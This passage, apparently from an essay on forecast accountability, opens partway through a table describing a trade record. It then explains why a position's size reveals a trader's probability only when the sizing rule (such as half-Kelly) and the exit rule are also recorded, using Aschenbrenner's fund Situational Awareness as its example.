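| Benchmark | A global share index and a chip index, from 1 January 2027 | Whether any gain came from the theme or the choice of companies |
| Size | 10% of the trader's own wealth, half the Kelly amount, no borrowing | How strongly the trader believes the forecast |
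| Exit rule | Sell half if the shares double, and everything if revenue is below $250 billion in December 2027 | Whether the trader changed the plan afterwards |

A position's size shows what probability a trader assigned to an event only if the record also gives the sizing rule. A trader who stakes 29% of their wealth at a price of 0.30 could be a full-Kelly bettor who thinks the event has a 50% chance or a half-Kelly bettor who thinks it has a 70% chance. The record also needs the exit rule, because a trader without one can call a losing position a long-term investment or claim to have planned a lucky sale.

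The forecasts in Aschenbrenner's November letter, as reported in the press, have dates but no probabilities. Readers will be able to tell whether each came true, but not whether he was overconfident. Hedge funds reasonably object to publishing their positions, since other traders bet against Situational Awareness's holdings in July after working out what it owned. But a fund could publish its probabilities immediately and its positions several months later.
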